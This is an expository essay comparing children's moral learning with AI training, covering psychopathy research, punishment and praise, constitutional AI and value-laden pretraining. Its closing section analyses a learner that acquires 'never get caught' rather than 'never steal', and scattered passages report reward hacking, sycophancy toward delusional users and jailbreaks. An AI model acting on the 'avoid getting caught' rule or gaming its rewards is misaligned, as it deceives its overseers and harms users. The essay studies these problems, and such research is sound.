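Many findings fit Blair's account. *Psychopathy to Altruism* cites an analysis of 26 studies in which psychopathic people were worse at recognising all the basic emotions from faces and voices, especially fear and sadness. *Involving Parents in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* reports that, in brain scans, young people with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits had a weaker amygdala response to frightened faces than healthy children or children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

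As with heat and pain, detecting distress is different from disliking it. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, a review of the research, finds that psychopathic people generally share other people's feelings less. It finds mixed evidence on whether they are worse at working out what others feel. Someone who detects distress without disliking it could use that ability to manipulate people.

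Some of the difference may come from where people look. Children with psychopathic traits recognised fear better when experimenters told them to look at the eyes in a picture. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because psychopathic people also have trouble recognising fear in voices and in written statements. Other researchers think that psychopathic people can respond to emotion but seldom do so without a reason. Brain scans don't settle the matter, because when researchers combined 23 imaging studies, covering 534 cases and 594 controls, they found no single region where the results agreed, although the scattered findings mapped onto a common network.

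### Learning from punishment

A simpler explanation may also be that psychopathic people learn less from anything unpleasant. In an early study, David Lykken found that they sweated less at a signal for electric shock and were worse at avoiding responses that brought punishment. A child like this might ignore a friend's tears for the same reason they ignore a scolding, and the theory would need no separate mechanism for other people's pain.

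Later experiments have given mixed support to this idea. A common test is passive avoidance, in which people learn by trial and error to respond to items that win points and not to items that lose them. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* compared people who had committed no offences with two groups of offenders who had antisocial personality disorder, one with psychopathy and one without (65 participants in all). Both groups of offenders tended to make more mistakes, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the size of the penalty had no clear effect on any group. Because the trend also appeared in offenders without psychopathy, it provides little evidence about psychopathy in particular. In a sample of women, the psychopathic participants didn't show the deficit that psychopathic men typically show on this kind of test.

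Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, pooled studies of the rival theory that psychopathic people have trouble adjusting their behaviour once they are focused on something else. The average correlation was 0.20, so psychopathy accounted for about 4% of the variation in performance. The difficulty also appeared in tasks that didn't involve threat or emotion, which counts against the view that psychopathy is only a lack of fear.

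A person can also learn differently without performing worse. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* (Oba, Katahira and Ohira, 2019) describes a task with rewards and punishments, given to 43 students and then to another 55. Students with more psychopathic traits did as well as the others. But when the researchers fitted a learning model to the choices, those students had a lower learning rate when a loss was possible and the outcome was better than expected. They seemed to learn less from escaping a loss.

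One result contradicts the idea of an unresponsive amygdala. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* reports that more psychopathic offenders held back less in response to signals of something unpleasant, but their amygdala reacted more strongly while they were learning these signals. They may have registered the warning without letting it stop them.

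*Exploring when to exploit* used painful punishments, which are closer to a hot stove than punishments that don't hurt. It found that people with stronger affective psychopathic traits, such as a lack of empathy, learned from these punishments in unusual ways. One of its researchers told PsyPost in *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* that people with more manipulative traits responded well to painful punishments but seemed unmotivated by rewards. Averaging the two groups could hide both effects, which may be one reason earlier results are so inconsistent.

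*Annual Research Review* reports that children with conduct disorder, a pattern of serious antisocial behaviour, learn less from unpleasant events. Three-year-olds whose bodily responses showed less learning from such events committed more crimes as adults. Most studies found that young people with conduct disorder reacted normally to the unpleasant event itself, which suggests that they disliked it but learned less from it. Some studies found a weaker reaction too.

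In *Dysfunction in differential reward-punishment responsiveness in conduct disorder*, Zhang, Aloi and colleagues (2023) scanned 178 adolescents, 101 of whom had conduct disorder. Among those with the disorder, an abnormal difference between the brain's responses to reward and punishment was associated with more severe callous-unemotional traits but not with irritability. But in *The Impact of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Externalizing Tendencies on Neural Responsivity*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe earlier findings on these traits and punishment as mixed.

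The evidence makes it likely that people with psychopathic traits learn differently from bad outcomes, though the average difference is modest. It supports Blair's specific claim less well, because most of the learning tests punished the participants themselves and didn't measure what they learned from someone else's pain. The cause is also harder to identify in psychopathy than in an inability to feel pain, which doctors can trace to a fault in particular genes. Lack of empathy is part of the definition of psychopathy, so finding it in psychopathic people doesn't explain why they hurt others.

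Even the idea that psychopathic people lack a moral sense is uncertain. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) note in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* that a decade of experiments on it had produced inconsistent findings.

### Fur coats and upbringing

If children need built-in machinery to learn from other people's distress, raising a machine kindly may not make it kind. Yudkowsky argued this in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, written when some researchers were still trying to program knowledge into computers one fact at a time.

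In the argument's example, one animal grows a thick fur coat whatever the weather, and another grows it only in the cold. Cold alone can't produce the second animal's coat. The animal also needs all the genes for growing fur, a way to sense cold, and a connection between the two, so its response to the environment requires more innate complexity than an unconditional coat would. By the same reasoning, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly has innate machinery for responding to kindness, which a lizard lacks.

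Byrnes gives a similar example, in which a program wanders around a loving family's home until it finds a chessboard. It then spends ten years playing chess against itself, so it learns only about chess even though it grew up with a family.

In a later conversation, Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, discussed how much machinery this might take. Yudkowsky put the human genome at 750 megabytes and guessed that 90% of it does nothing and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes to hold everything innate about human kindness. He suggested that evolution fit it in by reusing old parts. People already predicted others by running their own brains in a kind of pretend mode, so a very simple extra circuit could make them feel some of what they imagined. This would explain why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his foot.

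This partly weakens the case for pessimism, because engineers might be able to copy the extra circuit if it is simple. Alexander asked why they couldn't, and Yudkowsky replied that current training methods adjust a huge network all at once and would not produce anything like a brain that grew from a compact set of evolved instructions.

The fur coat argument is right that a system can't respond to its upbringing without something that makes it respond, but it doesn't show that someone has to design each response in advance. An animal must already have the instructions for making fur, because cold air doesn't contain them. A kind parent's behaviour does contain information about how to be kind, and a general learning system may be able to use it. Language models answer French questions in French, although no programmer wrote a rule for that. Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really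 going to write a machine's emotional reactions line by line, but they don't have to write most of a language model's reactions.

Yudkowsky's historical evidence is weaker. The Soviet Union tried to raise a selfless New Soviet Man through education and propaganda, and Yudkowsky treats the attempt as an experiment whose failure refuted the belief that upbringing can produce any kind of person. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a classic example, but they cite no study of the people it was supposed to change.

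The Soviet attempt to teach selflessness had no comparison group and no agreed measure of selflessness. Soviet children also grew up with their own families, in an economy that often rewarded looking after oneself. The attempt's failure may show that posters and school lessons can't overcome those influences. It also aimed for perfect selflessness, which is much more than most parents or AI developers hope for.

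In the conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky called this answer "facile" and offered a second one, based on the Wason selection task. In this puzzle, people see cards and decide which ones to turn over to check a rule, such as "if a card has an even number on one side, the other side is red". Most do badly, but they do much better when the rule is about catching cheats, such as people who drink alcohol under age. The usual explanation is that humans have a built-in ability to detect cheating.

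A comment on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* disputes this. Anyone who hears the words "alcohol" and "under 18" can guess the rule, so people may do well because they already know it. The researchers had tried to exclude this explanation by using rules about familiar things, such as "if a person goes to Boston, then he takes the subway". But nobody would guess that rule, so the comparison wasn't fair.

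Creole languages are a better example. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages develop a full language with its own grammar, which they can't simply have copied from the adults. This is good evidence that children have built-in machinery for language, though it doesn't show that kindness works the same way.

### What twin studies measure

Byrnes relies on twin and adoption research for the claim that parents have little lasting effect on adult personality. The basic method compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that differ between people. It divides the differences between people into three portions: A for genes, C for whatever the family does to make its children alike, and E for everything else. The similarity of each kind of twin is then

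identical twins: A + C  
fraternal twins: A/2 + C

Suppose researchers measure kindness, and the scores correlate at 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. The difference, 0.20, is A/2, so A is 0.40, C is 0.05 and E is 0.55. A newspaper might report that kindness is 40% genetic and that parents hardly matter.

That would be a mistake, because C includes only influences that make siblings alike. If a strict father makes one twin considerate and the other rebellious, his influence goes into E. E also includes measurement error and luck. Byrnes gives the example of a woman who was happier at 40 than at 39 because she had left a job she hated. An identical twin would probably not have changed jobs in the same year, so the two would differ for a reason unrelated to genes or parents.

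Genes can also work through upbringing. A cheerful baby may get more smiles from everyone, and the smiles may make the child more sociable. Twin studies count this as a genetic effect even though other people's behaviour is a necessary part of it. The results also apply only to the kinds of family in the sample. If few of the children suffered abuse or neglect, the study can't be used to estimate their effects. And if nearly every family in a country teaches that slavery is wrong, that teaching creates no differences between children, so it doesn't show up in C however powerful it is.

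The same limit applies to the machinery in the fur coat argument. Heritability measures how much genetic differences explain the differences between people, so anything innate that everyone shares hardly affects it. Genes build legs, but most people missing a leg lost it in an accident or operation, so the number of legs a person has is barely heritable. If nearly every child is born with the capacity to be upset by a friend's crying, twin studies can't detect that capacity. They can suggest that ordinary differences between homes matter less than many parents believe, but they can't show what would happen if a learner without human genes grew up in one of those homes.

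### Sympathy from the written word

Language models lack the inborn machinery for sympathy, but they may be able to learn its results from text. People with working sympathy have written down an enormous number of their reactions to other people's pain, and a model that learns to predict this writing also learns when those reactions occur. Aydin and colleagues' proposal to put values into the training text from the start depends on something like this.

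Byrnes has pointed out a limit of this kind of learning. A model trained only to predict what people say will produce "I'm hungry" where a person would probably say it, whether or not the machine is short of power. It will likewise produce "I'm so sorry" where a sympathetic person would. That may be good enough for someone asking a chatbot for comfort, but it is less clear what the model will do in a situation no one has written about.

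The spider example also raises the question of whether sympathy learned from text can last when nothing in the reward function responds to suffering. Byrnes expects it to fade in a brain that never stops learning. A released language model doesn't have this problem because its weights no longer change.

Before release, the way a model's answers are scored affects which habits it keeps. Suppose a pretrained model tends to ask if a user is all right when they mention chest pain in the middle of a question about spreadsheets. If asking doesn't change the score, the average pressure on that habit is zero, as it was when someone disconnected the stove. If the grader lowers the score for going off topic, training will gradually remove the habit. Training on other tasks can also change it by accident, because a model uses the same weights for many things.

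Training on human ratings adds a signal that resembles approval reward more than sympathy reward. Raters score how good an answer seems, which may differ from how the person who acts on it will fare. A user with a delusion, for example, may well give the highest rating to the answer that confirms it. Yudkowsky and Soares point to cases in which ChatGPT seemed to lead mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis.

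## What punishments and explanations tell a learner

A stove burns any hand that touches it, whatever the child was trying to do. A parent who says "no" is reacting to something the child did, and usually hopes the child will work out what it was. A child can therefore learn from a scolding as they would from a burn, as something unpleasant that follows an action, or treat it as a message about what the parent wants.

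*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with Alex, a two-year-old who uses the toilet for the first time and gets a hug and some candy. Alex might conclude that the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that using it must be right, since his parents gave him candy for it. He would use the toilet again in either case, so an observer can't tell which conclusion he has reached. Psychologists have often assumed that praise and scolding work through the same learning mechanisms as any other pleasant or unpleasant event, according to *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017).

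### A dog that never goes indoors

The two ways of learning lead to different behaviour when a task has several steps. Suppose a dog called Fido has to walk from the gate to the middle of a path and then into the house. His owner praises each step towards the house (+1) and ignores each step back (0), so walking straight in earns 2.

If Fido wants as much praise as possible and has ten steps before the day ends, he can do better than going straight into the house. He can walk to the middle and back four times, which earns 4, and then go in for another 2, for a total of 6. If the day never ends, he can walk back and forth forever at an average of 0.5 per step, and he has no reason to go in. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle. Scolding him by 0.5 for each step back doesn't help, because each loop still gains him 0.5. The owner has to take away at least as much for a step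 back as she gives for a step forward, or praise him only for entering the house.

A learner that treats praise as a message doesn't have this problem. It uses the feedback to estimate what the teacher wants:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

Suppose Fido is in the middle of the path and thinks it equally likely that his owner wants him to go forward or back. He expects her to praise the right move 90% of the time and the wrong move 10%. If she praises him for stepping forward, the probability that forward is right rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. If she praises a second step forward, it rises to about 0.99. He would learn almost nothing from more praise after that, so he goes indoors.

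### How people teach

Ho and Cushman's team wanted to know which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 cartoon dogs each make one move on a grid of nine tiles with a path, a garden and a house. After each move, they chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. They also said what they thought a dog would prefer, and 25 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by two praises than nothing. Based on participants' own answers about what dogs prefer, 36 of the 39 had responded in ways that created at least one loop of moves a reward-seeking dog would want to repeat.

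The researchers tested whether people treat praise as a message but use a biscuit as an incentive. They gave 40 people a scale with only physical responses (a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only words. Almost the same number created loops in each group, 36 in the first and 35 in the second.

The teachers gave feedback in different ways. Fifteen of the original 39 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the researchers had expected. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which the researchers hadn't predicted. That could be a way of teaching "stay on the path" first and the rest later.

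Teachers also praised less as the dog improved. In one version, a dog that did the task perfectly for two days and then walked a six-step loop still earned 0.67 on average for the loop. After seven perfect days, another dog earned only 0.19 for the same loop, which was not reliably different from zero. People therefore wean a learner off praise slowly, which creates a difficulty for machines that learn from them. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) recommends reading feedback as a comment on behaviour, such as "that was good" or "that was bad", but points out that earlier methods that read it this way assumed the comment doesn't depend on how well the learner already behaves. In practice, people can praise a behaviour less while still approving of it, as parents do when they stop praising a six-year-old for using the toilet.

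In the last set of experiments, people taught programs that really learned. Each of three versions had 180 participants, who each trained one of six programs. Four were designed to collect as much reward as possible, and two were designed to treat feedback as a message about what the teacher wanted. People managed to teach all six to stay on the path, but they could reliably teach the whole task only to those two, while the others stayed outside and collected praise. The results were the same when the learner was a cartoon four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without getting mud on the carpet.

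The reward-seeking programs could learn the task. Simulated teachers who rewarded arrival and punished wrong turns taught it to all six. But the human teachers didn't reduce their praise when a program began to exploit it. In the first version, they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were also harder to train than those that learned by habit. Across the experiments, people tended to do worse at teaching programs that were better at maximising reward, which is evidence against the hope that more capable machines will be easier to teach.

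However, the teachers in these experiments were online volunteers, and the learners were cartoons with no wishes of their own. A real dog goes inside when it is tired or hungry. The experiments also tested how people teach rather than how children learn.

Other research suggests that people expect learners to interpret punishment too. In the four experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a painful one. They also expected a punishment to teach more when its message was easier to infer. Ho and Cushman's team cite work by Meyer and colleagues on how praise can backfire. Learners usually take praise well, but if they believe the teacher already knows their ability, they may take praise badly and criticism well. Praise for an easy sum, unlike a burn from a hot stove, can suggest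 that the teacher expects very little of the learner.

A single penalty can also mean more than one thing. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal, who noticed that people training an agent sometimes used a negative reward to mean both "that was wrong" and "now put it right". To act on the second meaning, they had a virtual agent that was learning to bake a cake reverse its last action, where it could, after a negative reward. This agent learned the task with fewer attempts and failures than a standard version.

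Chatbot developers face the same choice when they use human ratings. A rater who gives a good mark to a helpful hint probably means "that was a good hint". But a tutoring program trained to maximise the total of such marks has the same incentive to drag out a lesson as the imagined AI therapist had to drag out treatment.

### Mild and severe threats

*Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) found that a mild threat did more than a severe one to change what children wanted. If a punishment were only an incentive, the severe threat should have worked better.

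The experimenter spent several weeks playing with the children at a Harvard preschool so they would know him well. Then 22 of them, aged about four, each ranked five toys. He put the child's second favourite on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild-threat condition, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe-threat condition, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Each child went through both conditions, about 45 days apart, and none played with the forbidden toy in either.

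When the experimenter came back, the child ranked the toys again. Several weeks after the second session, 11 of the children took part in a comparison without any threat, in which he took the second-ranked toy with him.

| Condition | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked the toy less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy removed | 7 | 4 | 0 |

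Children tended to like the toy more after a severe threat (second row), but also after it was taken away without a word (third row), perhaps because they had grown bored with the other four. So the severe threat probably had little effect on how much they liked the toy, whereas the mild threat worked against a general tendency to like it more.

Aronson and Carlsmith explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that don't fit together. A child who wants the tank but isn't playing with it needs a reason. "He would go away for ever" is a good reason, but "he would be annoyed" is a weak one, so a child who hears only the second decides that the tank isn't much fun. BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* offers another explanation, self-perception, in which the child notices that they are leaving the tank alone and infers, without feeling any discomfort,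 that they can't like it much.

Both explanations differ from learning from a burn, because the children's preferences changed through what they had heard and then chosen to do. No child disobeyed, so the experimenter never carried out a threat. A reinforcement learner that never touches the forbidden toy likewise never receives the penalty, so the penalty's size can't affect what it learns.

It is less clear how long the change lasts. When the children returned for a second session, five of the 11 who had first heard the mild threat still ranked the toy lower, as did two of the 11 who had first heard the severe one. With so few children, the difference was not statistically significant. Jonathan Freedman tested behaviour instead of rankings in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He gave children a mild or severe warning not to play with a very desirable toy. Those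 who resisted got another chance to play with it several weeks later, when the threat no longer applied. BCcampus reports that the effect of the mild threat lasted for those weeks.

A large test has since cast doubt on the theory behind both studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes the test, which had nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. It used a different design, in which researchers got people to act against their beliefs and then checked whether the beliefs shifted to match. The expected effect did not appear. In *When Replication Fails*, the researchers consider whether participants had felt free enough to refuse, and criticise the wider field for studies that were too small. The large test doesn't show that the toy experiments were wrong, but 22 children from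 one preschool are a small basis for advice to parents.

Upbringing may also affect dissonance. In *Socialization of Dissonance Processes*, Ellithorpe, Ewoldsen and Fazio found that how strongly people reacted varied with whether they remembered their parents as authoritarian and whether they had learned to link responsibility with consequences. If so, a mild threat may work differently on children from different homes.

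### Reasons and power

Parents can also give a child a better reason than either threat. The psychologist Martin Hoffman described three kinds of discipline. In the first, power assertion, a parent uses force, threats or the loss of privileges. In the second, the parent withdraws affection. In the third, induction, the parent points out what the child's action did to someone else, as in "Maya is crying because you took her truck". Hoffman expected induction to contribute most to a child's morality.

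Hoffman's explanation depends on what the child pays attention to. A child who loses their dessert thinks about dessert and the angry parent, while a child who hears about Maya thinks about Maya and, through sympathy, finds her distress unpleasant too. Because the parent has also said who caused the distress, the child can feel guilty instead of merely upset. Later the child may remember the point but forget that the parent made it, so that it feels like their own idea.

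This account depends on the child already being capable of sympathy, because "Maya is crying" is a good reason only for someone who cares that she is.

Studies of families often find that parents who reason with their children have more considerate children, but it is hard to tell which comes first, because calm children are easier to reason with. The same doubt applies to the surveys that Aronson and Carlsmith cite, in which parents who punished aggression severely had more aggressive children. The effect of either method is also hard to isolate because parents and children share genes and most parents both reason and punish.

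Reasons may not be enough by themselves. Ho's *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* gives the example of Eve, a four-year-old who builds castles out of dirt and then walks mud across the living room carpet. Ho thinks explaining why mud is bad would probably not stop her, and that her parents will need some rewards and punishments too. Hoffman likewise thought a parent may need to apply some pressure to make a child listen, but that too much would draw the child's attention back to the parent.

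### Moral rules and conventions

When young children are corrected, they seem to learn more than a list of forbidden acts. Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and other psychologists asked children about moral rules, such as not hitting, and conventions, such as where to sit at snack time. They asked whether it would be all right to break each rule if the teacher allowed it, or at another school that had no such rule. Even at preschool age, many children say that hitting would still be wrong but sitting somewhere else would be fine. They tend to explain their answer about hitting by the harm to the victim and their answer about seating by the rule.

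Peer pressure has a similar pattern. Children give way to it on both kinds of question, but more on conventions.

A child could not learn the difference between breaking a rule and hurting someone from the size of a punishment, because a teacher may scold just as loudly for leaving the table as for hitting. But the teacher will probably mention the rule when a child leaves the table, and the other child's sore arm when a child hits. The child who was hit will probably also be crying.

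Critics doubt that the line is so clear. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive acts that harmed nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many participants, especially poorer ones, considered such acts wrong everywhere. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found that many people who condemned whipping a sailor today thought it had been acceptable on a ship three hundred years ago, so their judgement of a harmful act did depend on the customs of the time. The original studies relied on simple playground examples, which may have made the two kinds of rule look more distinct than they are. Still, the critics' results mainly concern where people draw the line, and they don't refute the finding that a small child can think a teacher has no power to make hitting acceptable.

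A machine can't learn from scores alone which mistakes break a moral rule and which only break a convention. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot −1 for insulting a user and −1 for writing a date in the wrong format. If the chatbot was equally likely to make either mistake, the learning rule treats them alike. Yet insulting the user should still count as wrong when a customer asks for a different house style, while the date format should not. A pretrained model may already distinguish the two because so much human writing does, but the penalty adds nothing to that distinction.

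### Written principles in training

Developers can put the missing reason into words. The best-known method is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. According to Drechsler and Plump, developers use written principles mainly to generate criticisms, revisions, preferences and learning signals.

The original method had two stages. In the first, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle, and writes a better one. For example, if someone asks what sedative would keep a neighbour's dog quiet, the model might first name a drug and a dose. Given the principle that it should avoid helping people cause harm, it might then suggest talking to the neighbour instead. The developers train the model to give the improved answer to the original question. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to a principle, and the developers build a reward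 function from its choices, much as they do with human raters.

The principles are explicit, but little of the reasoning has to reach the trained model. In the first stage, the model practises giving the better answer without seeing the principle or the criticism. In the second, it receives only a score based on the principle. This is much like a parent who consults a book of ethics in private and then praises or scolds without explaining why.

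Another option is to include the reasons in the answers the model learns to produce. Suppose the better answer says that the model won't suggest a dose because the drug could kill the dog. Training then makes that reason more probable along with the refusal, which ties the refusal to the dog's safety. The model may then correctly handle a question about a neighbour's cat, whereas a model trained only on refusals might learn to avoid the word "sedative" and be useless to a vet. An explanation also carries far more information than a score, which is why Turing wanted a language for teaching his child machine.

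The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, but it mostly explains how the model should weigh considerations and why. Anthropic uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations in which its principles matter, rankings of answers, and material that teaches the model about the document. The model can therefore learn from the text directly as well as from scores based on it.

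Mossakowski and Grass (2026) note in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* that this constitution allows Claude some independence but leaves final decisions to people. They compare alignment training to Freud's superego, the part of the mind that holds the rules a child adopts from others. In their view, models trained with human feedback act in accordance with norms without understanding them, in the sense that the models could not produce similar norms themselves.

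That test is too easy, because a current language model can write a sensible code of conduct for a hospital or a chess club and explain each rule. Mossakowski and Grass make a better point using Kant's distinction between acting in accordance with duty and acting for the sake of duty. A model can learn that a refusal usually comes with a paragraph about the dog's safety, and write that paragraph, even if the dog's safety has no influence on whether it refuses. Children do this too. The first thing they learn to say about hitting is often "because it's not nice," and they learn to say it some time before they stop hitting.

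To find out whether explanations help, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same decisions and give only one copy the reasons. They would then compare the copies in situations unlike those in training. The copy without reasons would need some extra text, so that it didn't do worse merely because it had less to learn from. Researchers could also repeat the test with bad reasons attached to the same good decisions, to see whether the content of the explanations mattered or only their presence.

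Text can have a large effect on what a model does, and in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, invented documents had a large effect on whether o3 kept its promise. The documents described who would reward what, not whether promises were important. They may therefore have changed the model's beliefs without changing its values, just as learning that a queue leads to ice cream can make someone join it without making them like ice cream more. A constitution is supposed to influence what the model does with such information. Instructions during training can matter in a similar way, since a model rewarded for cheating may learn something different if it has been told that cheating is allowed.

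### Raising a model from the first token

The model-raising proposal would start giving reasons much earlier. Aydin and colleagues object that developers now build a model's abilities first and add values afterwards, which they compare to putting lipstick on a pig. They point out that clever prompts can get around these values, and that further training for a harmless purpose can accidentally damage them.

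One proposal is to rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I". The model would learn to predict an account by someone reading *Moby Dick* today, instead of the bare text of the novel. A dry article on forestry might become a conversation with a kind grandfather who explains how to cut timber and why one should look after a forest. The material would come in a deliberate order, whereas ordinary pretraining mostly shuffles its text at random. Early text would define honesty in simple terms, later text would describe historical cases of corruption, and the hardest dilemmas from journalism, medicine and law would come last.

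Aydin and colleagues expect the "I" to connect everything the model learns. If the model always learns chemistry from the perspective of someone who cares about safety, it may be harder for anyone to get the model to use that knowledge without regard for safety.

An existing language model would do the rewriting, because there is too much text for people to rewrite by hand. The existing model has the same weakness that the new one is supposed to avoid, but Aydin and colleagues argue that a model whose values fail under attack can still behave well when nobody is attacking it. It could rewrite the text in a protected setting, and the new model would learn only from the result. That answers the worry about jailbreaks, but the new model would also inherit any mistakes the existing model makes when it is behaving normally. If the existing model tends to flatter people, the grandfather will too,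 in millions of conversations.

One of the sample texts shows how this kind of lesson can easily go wrong. The grandfather says that if you are kind to others, they will be kind to you, and the narrator agrees. This teaches kindness as a way to get something back. A model that learned it would have no reason to be kind to someone who could not return the favour. The parent Hoffman describes would instead have talked about how the other person felt.

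It is also unclear how much the order of the lessons matters. A child's early lessons may last because the parents keep repeating them. A network can lose old skills as it learns new ones, so simple stories about honesty at the start of training might have little influence after trillions of further tokens. Aydin and colleagues would keep values in the text throughout training, which should help but would make it hard to tell how much starting early had contributed.

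Their paper sketches a programme and reports no experiments. It cites *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, published in 2023 by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, as an encouraging first attempt. Korbak's team had a program score the pretraining text and label passages as good or bad, so that the model could learn from the bad ones while learning that they were bad. When they asked the model for good text, it produced up to ten times less of the content they wanted to avoid, such as insults or leaked personal details. This supports starting early, but the work didn't involve a first-person narrator, a grandfather or a curriculum, and avoiding insults is a much narrower aim than having good values.

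The central claim could be tested. If values and abilities are hard to separate in a raised model, training away the values should damage the abilities too. Researchers could train an ordinary model and a raised one on the same harmful examples, count how many it takes to change each, and then check whether the raised model has become worse at chemistry. The two models would need to start with equal ability, which may be the expensive part. Developers might dislike a positive result, since many of them want a neutral base model that they can adapt to different products. Aydin and colleagues answer that a product is not worth much if a cunning prompt can turn it against its owner.

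Even if developers raised a model successfully, they would be unsure what it had learned. Drechsler and Plump therefore want to add values that a program can check. Their system gives each principle a priority, such as 100 for protecting life and 50 for truthfulness. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, telling the truth violates the principle of protecting life and lying violates truthfulness, so the system chooses the lie. Nobody has to write an exception for attackers, and the record still shows that the answer was untruthful. When two actions rank equally, the system reports that it can't decide, and a teacher can use the case in the next lesson.

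The program can compare violations only after something else has identified them. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user's decision. If the part of the system that interprets the conversation doesn't recognise the pressure as manipulation, the checker will find no violation.

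## Whether the learner acquires the rule or learns not to be caught

A hot stove burns whoever touches it, whether or not anyone is watching, but parents can punish only the thefts they find out about. A child punished for taking biscuits could therefore learn either "never steal" or "never get caught stealing".

### Two rules that can earn the same reward

Suppose a child has ten chances to take a biscuit. Each theft is worth 1 to the child if the parents don't discover it and −3 if they do. A child who never steals ends up with 0. A child who only wants to avoid getting caught steals whenever it looks safe.

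| Thefts the parents would miss | Thefts that look safe to the child | Reward for "never steal" | Reward for "never get caught stealing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Those 2 | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 2 | Those 2 and 2 others | 0 | 2 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −4 |

If the parents notice every theft and the child knows it, the two rules produce the same behaviour and the same reward, so the parents can't tell which one the child has learned. Once the parents miss some thefts, a child who can tell which thefts they'll miss does better by stealing. But a child who overestimates this ability does worse than an honest one. With these numbers, stealing brings more reward than honesty only if the child is right about more than three quarters of the thefts that look safe.

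*Reward Function Design* sets out two ways this can go wrong, which alignment researchers name separately. If the parents punish every theft and the child still learns only to avoid getting caught, that is goal misgeneralisation, because the child's goal fits the training but differs from the intended one elsewhere. If the parents miss some thefts, the penalties as applied make stealing worthwhile, and taking advantage of this is specification gaming.

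Early demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation used video games. In the best known, from the early 2020s, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had always coincided in training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. But nobody was trying to catch the agent misbehaving, so the experiment doesn't show that learners prefer rules about getting caught.

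### A child too young to hide a theft

Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI system would learn a rule or learn only to avoid being caught breaking it. Alexander began with a story psychologists tell, in which punished children learn some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". A few, such as sociopaths, learn only the second, but most develop a real aversion to stealing that grows into a sense of ethics. He asked why an AI could not do the same.

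He suggested a way it could happen without any moral instinct. A five-year-old who wants a biscuit tries both rules. Children of that age are bad at hiding things, so they get caught even when they expect not to, as in the last row of the table. "Never steal" works better, so the child settles on it and stops experimenting. Ten years later the child could easily get away with stealing but never finds out.

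Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen with an arbitrary rule. A child might learn never to press a red button and never discover that pressing it is harmless if they also press a blue one. But he thought stealing would not work this way, because humans have too much built-in machinery for dealing with theft and cheating.

Alexander then asked whether our ancestors had been too stupid to use an "unless I get caught" exception well, so that evolution left it out. Yudkowsky thought this was part of a wider pattern, in which evolution can more easily produce an animal that dislikes rotten food than one that wants descendants and knows how rotten food affects its chances of having them. He added that humans may have an imperfect version of the exception, since children test what they can get away with. He speculated that a child who never suffers for behaving badly grows up to act like a spoiled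 aristocrat, but said he was no expert on child development.

Alexander eventually decided he had confused two kinds of learning. Evolution shaped the human brain over millions of years, and childhood then trains it by a different method. In a machine, one training process has to do both jobs. Yudkowsky also thought the answer about stealing mattered less than Alexander hoped, because even if an AI learned this lesson exactly as a child does, enough other things would go wrong to cause disaster.

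Researchers could test Alexander's explanation by teaching children a rule about stealing and an arbitrary rule about a button, enforcing both with equally reliable, mild penalties, and then stopping the penalties. If both rules lasted equally well, his explanation would be enough. If either rule outlasted the other, that would suggest that children have special machinery for rules about stealing.

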